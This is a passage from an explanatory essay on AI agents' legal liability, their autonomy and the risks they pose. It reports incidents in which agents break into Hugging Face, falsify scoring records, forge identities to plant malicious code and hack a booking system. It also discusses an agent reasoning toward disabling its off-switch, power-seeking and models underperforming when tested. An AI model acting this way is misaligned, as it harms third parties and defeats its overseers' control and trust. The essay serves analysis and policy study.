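The case is still far from a final judgment. In May 2025, the court provisionally allowed the age-discrimination claims to go ahead on behalf of a group that may include millions of applicants, according to Law and the Workplace's *AI Bias Lawsuit Against Workday Reaches Next Stage* (2025). HR Dive reports that Workday argued in January 2026 that the federal law on age discrimination does not protect job applicants from disparate impact. In *What the Court Actually did in Mobley v. Workday*, Bussing interprets an order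 of 6 March as changing very little. Mobley filed his third amended complaint later that month, and the law firm Duane Morris reports that the court denied most of Workday's request to dismiss parts of it. According to another firm, FMG, a ruling in June allowed the allegation that the software may pick up on signs of disability, such as gaps in employment. None of these rulings establishes that the software discriminated or that Workday was the employers' agent.

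### Which autonomy do these texts mean?

The European Union's AI Act defines an AI system partly by its "varying levels of autonomy", in wording close to California's. According to the Act's preamble, this means some independence from human involvement and some ability to work without human intervention, so the term describes how a system operates. The Act places duties on providers, who develop AI systems or have them developed, and on deployers, who use them. For high-risk systems, these duties include arranging human oversight, so under the Act greater autonomy is a reason for more oversight by people.

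| Text | Sense of autonomy | Whose conduct or knowledge matters |
|---|---|---|
| California, section 1714.46 | Operation in the definition; the ban on the defence seems to cover means and ends too | Anyone who developed, modified or used the system |
| EU AI Act | Operation | Providers and deployers |
| Civil Resolution Tribunal in Moffatt | None; the chatbot is part of the website | The airline's care |
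| Singapore Court of Appeal in Quoine | Operation, within rules that a programmer fixed | The programmer's knowledge, and that of whoever runs the program |
| Federal court in Mobley | Operation and some choice of means, as evidence of delegation | The company to which employers delegated decisions |

None of these texts makes a person's liability depend on whether the system has final goals of its own. WBUR's commentary and Neves's reported remarks used "autonomous" in a more demanding sense, so quoting them to show that an AI agent falls outside these laws would confuse two meanings of the word.

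### Crimes and other rules that require intent

Intent matters most in criminal law. Fraud, theft and many computer break-in offences require a guilty state of mind, and California's section applies to civil claims, so it doesn't help a prosecutor. The requirement causes little difficulty when people use an agent to carry out a crime they have planned. The law has long treated someone who sends an unwitting child to steal as the thief, and the operators behind GTG-1002 could hardly defend themselves by pointing out that Claude did most of the work.

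The hard cases are those in which the agent chose the crime. On the published evidence, nobody at OpenAI wanted its agents to break into Hugging Face. A person who did what the agents did would be an obvious suspect, but a prosecutor would struggle to prove an offence that requires intent or knowledge unless some person had it. A negligence claim would not face this obstacle. Hugging Face could cite the alarm of 27 June and the advice that there was no need to stop the run.

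Ayres and Balkin's proposal is least convincing in criminal law, which they mention among the areas where intent matters. They would replace intent with reasonable care wherever a program acts. But the defendant in a criminal trial would be a person or a company, and a person can go to prison. The concern for liberty that they set aside for programs applies fully to a human defendant. It would be fair to fine a careless engineer or make her employer pay damages, but not to convict her of a burglary that she neither planned nor knew about.

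Intent can also affect how much a defendant pays. In the United States, copyright infringement does not require intent, but wilful infringement can raise the damages to $150,000 per work. Ayres and Balkin argue that a language model cannot infringe wilfully. They suggest focusing on the developer's precautions, such as filters that stop a model from reproducing long passages of its training material. Under their proposal, a developer could claim fair use only if it had taken enough of these precautions.

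O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Law-Following AI* that agents should be designed to obey the law, because they may otherwise do things that would be illegal if a human did them. This could prevent some crimes for which no person would be guilty. But an agent can't avoid committing fraud, or its equivalent, unless its developers have decided what would count as the agent intending to deceive someone. False statements alone are not enough, since honest people make them too. Courts can often decide who pays without knowing whether an agent has intentions, but engineers who want an agent to follow laws about intent need at least a working definition of the agent's intent.

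## What the answer changes in judging the risk of agents

Suppose the inbox agent finds an old email containing the password to the stranger's website, logs in and corrects her tutorial itself. One person reading the log might blame the maintainer for leaving a password where the agent could find it. Another might say he should never have let the agent access other people's websites without his approval. A third might ask what the agent would have done if the password had failed, because an agent that looks for another way in is more dangerous than one that gives up. The first reader thinks the risk comes from people's mistakes and misuse, the second from the control that people cede, and the third from the goals that agents pursue.

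### The dispute over "rogue" AI

After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, many journalists wrote that AI had "gone rogue". Glyn Moody, in Techdirt's *AI Agents Are Not Going "Rogue"* (2026), calls the phrase an unhelpful anthropomorphism that makes good headlines but obscures important issues. Ahmed (2026), in *'Going rogue'*, adds that the phrase suits AI companies because people who believe agents act autonomously will hold humans less responsible. He quotes Kate Crawford of the University of Southern California, who uses the term "accountability laundering" for a situation where the designer, the deployer, the business customer and the user can all say that nobody knows yet who is responsible. Experiments partly support this concern. Participants blamed a user much less when the AI had chosen the harmful method, although human-sounding language by itself made little difference.

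If agents have no agenda, the danger must lie in misuse, bad design and poor management. Lewis, in *When You Talk to Your Pet Brick, Does It Talk Back?*, attributes AI's cyber risks to old problems such as weak authentication, misconfigured systems and unpatched flaws, which AI tools exploit better and faster. The Internet Governance Project's *Did an AI Application Really Bully a Human?* (2026) similarly traces the apparent autonomy in laboratory tests to specialised and often conflicting instructions from the experimenters. Bode, in *AI Doomsday Bullshit Is Getting Tired*, quotes Oli Buckley of Loughborough University, who says the models at Hugging Face developed no agenda of their own, but had an objective and an environment that rewarded successful exploitation.

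Better isolation, or a decision to act on the alarm of 27 June, would probably have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, but a security flaw doesn't explain why an agent tried to get into a system. Anil Seth, a neuroscientist at the University of Sussex, said the agents in an incident involving Anthropic's models had done exactly what people told them to do. That may be true of that incident, but it doesn't fit the one the UK's AI Security Institute disclosed on 4 August. During a cybersecurity test, an agent running on Anthropic's Mythos model tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project. Techdirt reports that the agent researched the project's maintainers, invented several identities to get one of them to approve the code and, when someone challenged it, edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The institute says the agent did this without specific prompting.

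The word "rogue" is confusing because it can mean either having an agenda of one's own or exceeding one's authority. A rogue trader makes bets his bank doesn't allow, often to make money for the bank. The Hugging Face agents were rogue in the second sense even if Buckley is right about their agenda. An agent with no final goals of its own may therefore still go beyond its instructions.

In a report by the Turkish news agency Anadolu, Cornell computer scientist John Thickstun warns against treating every incident as evidence of rogue AI, and points out that companies like OpenAI have an interest in hyping what their systems can do. In the same report, Harvard security expert Bruce Schneier thinks the incidents have become too common to dismiss as publicity. The AI Security Institute's disclosure supports his view, because the institute is a government body that doesn't sell AI models.

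They disagree less about how the incidents happen. Both describe agents that pursue the objective someone gave them, but by a method that person did not intend. Schneier compares such an agent to a genie that grants a wish in an unwelcome way, and says that agents are not trying to be malicious. His "perfect example" is an Australian man's agent, which was supposed to get him into a busy Pilates class. It reportedly hacked the gym's booking system and cancelled another customer's reservation.

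### The control that people cede

Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) argue in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* that the risk to people grows as users cede more control to a system. They note that AI agents are not known to have mental states, which suggests that they lack genuine agency, but their case for limiting autonomy does not depend on this.

One of their examples involves no AI agent. In 1980, computers falsely indicated that more than 2,000 Soviet missiles were heading for North America, and bomber crews rushed to their stations. People discovered the error by comparing warning systems. The computers had no intention of starting a war, but they could have contributed to one if nobody had checked.

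Mitchell and colleagues rank systems by what the model decides:

| System | What the model decides | Who controls what |
|---|---|---|
| Simple processor | Nothing about the course of the program | People control everything |
| Router | Which path the program takes | People decide how functions work; the system decides when they run |
| Tool call | Which tool to use, and with what inputs | People decide what the functions do; the system decides how to carry them out |
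| Multi-step agent | What to do next and whether to continue | People decide which functions exist; the system decides which to use, when and how |
| Fully autonomous agent | What new code to write and run | The system |

At every level of autonomy except the highest, developers control the code that the system can use, so they can, for example, block it from contacting third parties. An agent that writes and runs its own code can create security breaches they did not foresee. Steps that are harmless separately may also be dangerous together, and an agent that operates a computer as a person would can delete files or spend money without setting off a warning. Mitchell and colleagues therefore want developers not to build fully autonomous agents, to build reliable overrides, and to find ways to verify that agents stay within set limits.

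They reviewed research, product descriptions and news reports to assess benefits and risks under fourteen values, such as privacy and efficiency. The review gives good reasons to expect more risk at higher levels of autonomy, but it does not measure how often harm occurs at each level. It is also unclear which agents they would rule out. Their table puts any system that writes and runs new code at the highest level, which would include ordinary coding agents. Elsewhere they say that a fully autonomous agent does this "beyond predefined constraints", so a coding agent in a sealed environment might not count.

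Adewumi, Alkhaled and colleagues (2025) chose a title very similar to Mitchell and colleagues', *AI Must not be Fully Autonomous*, but they define full autonomy differently. For them, a fully autonomous system can develop its own objectives and has no responsible human oversight. An unsupervised agent that writes its own programs to clear the maintainer's inbox could be fully autonomous by Mitchell and colleagues' definition but not by theirs. Yet they also think an unsupervised weapon can pose an existential threat merely by adapting to its surroundings, so they evidently don't believe a machine has to set its own goals to be seriously dangerous.

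Risk depends on what an agent can access as well as how much control people cede to it. People can also have control in name only, as OpenAI did during the attack on Hugging Face. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 participants were less likely to correct an AI system's wrong suggestions when doing so took extra effort. Requiring approval for every action will not help much if the person responsible for approval has stopped reading the requests.

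### Power as a subgoal

The philosopher Nick Bostrom's thesis of *instrumental convergence* gives a reason to care about goals as well as control. It holds that agents with very different final goals will tend to adopt some of the same subgoals, such as staying in operation and acquiring resources, because these help achieve almost any goal. The computer scientist Stuart Russell gives the example of a machine that has to fetch coffee. It can't do this if it is switched off, so it has a reason to avoid that even if nobody programmed it to value survival.

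Suppose an agent assigns a value of 1 to finishing its task and 0 to failing. If it leaves its off-switch alone, people sometimes stop it early, so it has a 90 per cent chance of finishing. If it disables the switch, the chance rises to 99 per cent.

- If only the task matters to the agent, disabling the switch is worth 0.99 and leaving it alone is worth 0.90, so the agent disables it.
- If training has also given the agent an aversion to tampering with the switch, worth −0.20, disabling it is worth only 0.99 − 0.20 = 0.79. The agent leaves it alone.

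An agent has a reason to seek power if it has a goal, even one assigned by a person, and some freedom in choosing how to pursue it. This applies whether the task is clearing an inbox or proving a theorem. An agent's lack of goals of its own is therefore little reassurance about this risk.

The thesis does not apply equally to every agent with a goal. Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, points out that the final goal must be large enough for power to be useful, and that the agent must be willing to go to extreme lengths to achieve the subgoals. An agent that only has to answer forty emails tonight gains nothing from a second data centre. The danger is greater if an agent considers long plans, cares about distant consequences and adapts when a plan fails. Ngo treats these traits as matters of degree, and thinks a system could become very intelligent without acquiring all of them.

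Ngo also distinguishes three ways in which AI systems might gain power:

- *They seek it as a means to something else.* The inbox agent might collect passwords because they let it deal with the causes of unwanted mail.
- *They seek it for its own sake.* If developers always rewarded an agent for accumulating resources during training, it might learn to treat resources as a final goal.
- *They gain it without aiming at it.* A company might let an agent order stationery, then choose suppliers, then set budgets, until nobody there could easily do the work without it.

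An agent without any goals could still gain power in the last of these ways. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) argues that people can lose control without an AI system gaining it, if AI causes enough disruption. For example, thousands of badly designed agents could overload a hospital's booking system until staff could no longer run it, even though no agent had taken control of it. People might also give up control on purpose. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) warns that loss of control could result from a deliberate decision to release highly agentic systems.

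There is some evidence from Hugging Face of agents seeking power as a means. Many joined the attack partly to obtain shared infrastructure or credentials. Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, said in September that the agents had worked hard to get better internet access, often because it might help the group in some general way rather than because they had a specific use for it. Instrumental convergence would lead us to expect this, but a habit from training, like the maze-solving model's tendency to pick up useless keys, could look the same. To distinguish these explanations, investigators could credibly tell a group of agents that extra access would not help with their task. Agents that wanted access only as a means should then stop collecting it.

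Current models' preferences change with the wording of a question, and the models often fail to use their abilities fully. Critics can argue that this makes them too inconsistent to pursue power over long periods, and it is a good reason to doubt that they have secret, long-term plans. It does not rule out an agent spending several days looking for a way round one obstacle, because that does not require stable opinions about everything.

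### Predictions and safeguards

The three views lead to different expectations about what happens when something in an agent's situation changes.

| | Risk comes mainly from mistakes and misuse | Risk comes mainly from ceded control | Risk comes mainly from the goals agents pursue |
|---|---|---|---|
| The operator gives clearer instructions | Most harmful behaviour stops, unless the operator wants it | Some errors stop, but the rest do as much damage as before | The agent avoids the forbidden method and may look for another |
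| The agent enters an unfamiliar context | It misreads the situation, with no consistent aim | Its errors do more damage the more it controls | It pursues the same goal by new means, including useful subgoals |
| Oversight becomes weaker | People miss more faults, but the agent behaves as before | More errors run their course because nobody interrupts them | The agent may do things it avoided when it expected people to notice |
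| Preferred safeguards | Permissions, better security, liability for developers and operators | Limits on autonomy, human approval, reliable overrides | Changes in training, tests in unfamiliar conditions, monitoring |

The Hugging Face incident fits parts of each column. OpenAI's preliminary finding is that such break-ins are much rarer with different instructions and software, which supports the emphasis on design. But many agents knowingly broke the rules, and some tried to falsify the record they expected a scorer to read. This behavior is easier to explain if they were pursuing a passing score.

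The claim in the row about oversight is the hardest to test. Bengio and colleagues report that models now regularly recognise when they are being evaluated, and that some have performed worse on capability tests after being told that a high score would lead to restrictions. Good behaviour in a test may therefore show only how a model behaves when it detects that it is being tested.

Other safeguards, such as permissions, are useful whether or not an agent pursues a goal, but they need to be stronger if it does, because the agent may search for their weaknesses. Suppose the maintainer blocks the stranger's website but forgets that the agent could reach it through a second account. If the agent had opened the site only because a password happened to be in front of it, this imperfect block will probably be enough. If the agent is trying to get the tutorial corrected, it may try one route after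 another until it finds the second account.

### Loss of control in the International AI Safety Report

The *International AI Safety Report*, which more than 100 experts helped to produce, includes all these concerns in its analysis of *loss of control*. By this, Bengio and colleagues mean that AI systems operate outside anyone's control and that regaining control is impossible or extremely costly. They list three conditions for it:

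- *Capability:* the systems can undermine human control, for instance by evading monitoring, carrying out long plans and resisting attempts to stop them.
- *Propensity:* the systems tend to use these capabilities harmfully. Someone may have instructed them to, or they may be misaligned, meaning that their behaviour conflicts with what developers, users or society intend.
- *Opportunity:* people deploy the systems where they can do serious harm. This depends on how critical the surroundings are, what the systems can reach and what they have permission to do.

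The relevant capabilities are defined only by what a system does and the effects of its behaviour, with no assumption about consciousness. Deception, for example, is behaviour that systematically produces false beliefs in others. The report can therefore assess these capabilities without first settling whether agents have intentions.

Experts disagree widely about how likely humans are to lose control of AI. Some consider human extinction plausible, while others think that AI systems will never have the necessary capabilities or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues wrote that current systems showed early signs of these capabilities, but not at levels that would enable loss of control, and that agents could not yet operate autonomously for long enough to cause it.

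That assessment predates the summer's incidents. In July, agents evaded their isolation and worked together for days, which weakens the report's reassurance about agents operating for long periods. But Hugging Face shut the agents out within a week, and OpenAI later deactivated the research model. The incident was not a loss of control in the report's sense, because people regained control and the harm was bearable.

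The analysis also covers only what the report calls *active* loss of control. The report separately discusses the *passive* kind, in which people come to rely on AI for so many decisions that they no longer really control the outcome. This resembles Ngo's case of systems that gain power without aiming at it, and it could happen even if no system were misaligned.

### An AI system without goals

Developers could try to remove the propensity for harm by building systems without goals. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, propose a "Scientist AI", which would explain the world and answer questions about it without trying to change it. They think dangerous agency requires intelligence, goal-directedness and "affordances", meaning ways to act on the world. Their design keeps intelligence, removes goal-directedness and limits affordances to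 giving probabilities as answers.

Proponents of a Scientist AI object to ordinary language models partly because these learn by imitating human writing. People have goals and sometimes lie, so a model that predicts what someone would write may reproduce the goals and the lies. A Scientist AI would instead estimate whether a statement is true, treating the fact that somebody wrote it as evidence to be explained.

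The system would have two parts. A *world model* would propose theories that explain the data, giving more weight to theories that are simpler and fit the data better. An *inference machine* would then estimate the probability of an answer Y to a question X by averaging over the theories:

P(Y given X) = the sum, over all theories, of P(theory given the data) × P(Y given X and that theory)

Suppose the inbox agent is about to run a script, and someone asks the Scientist AI how likely the script is to damage the stranger's website. One theory of how the site works has a probability of 0.7 and implies a 1 per cent chance of damage. A rival theory, with a probability of 0.3, implies a 40 per cent chance. The overall chance of damage is 0.7 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.40 = 0.127, or about 13 per cent. A system that considered only the likelier theory would estimate 1 per cent. If the maintainer had set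 a limit of 5 per cent, the Scientist AI would block the script.

Bengio and colleagues would use their proposed system, Scientist AI, as a guardrail for other agents and to help scientists generate hypotheses and design experiments. Its predictions could influence the world, for example if an election forecast affected how people vote. To prevent this, users could ask it what would happen if it did not exist. When Bengio and colleagues published the proposal, researchers had tried the inference methods only on small, specialised theories, and nobody had shown that they would work at the scale of leading models.

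The main objection is that people can build an agent around a system that has no goals. A user could ask the system what an agent would do next to achieve some goal, have other software carry out the answer, feed in the result and ask again. This is the same loop that turns a language model into an agent. Suppose the maintainer's software queries the Scientist AI for the action most likely to keep the inbox clear for ten years. An accurate answer might be to copy the program to several other computers, so that nobody can switch it off by accident. The agent would then have acquired survival as a subgoal, even though the Scientist AI it was built around has no wish to survive.

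Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that users could do this, on purpose or by accident. They propose that another copy of the Scientist AI check each question and answer, and withhold any answer whose estimated risk is too high. The checking system would have to be at least as capable as the one it checks. They add that technical measures are not enough without laws and international treaties, because a user who wants an unguarded agent has reason to leave out the checking system.
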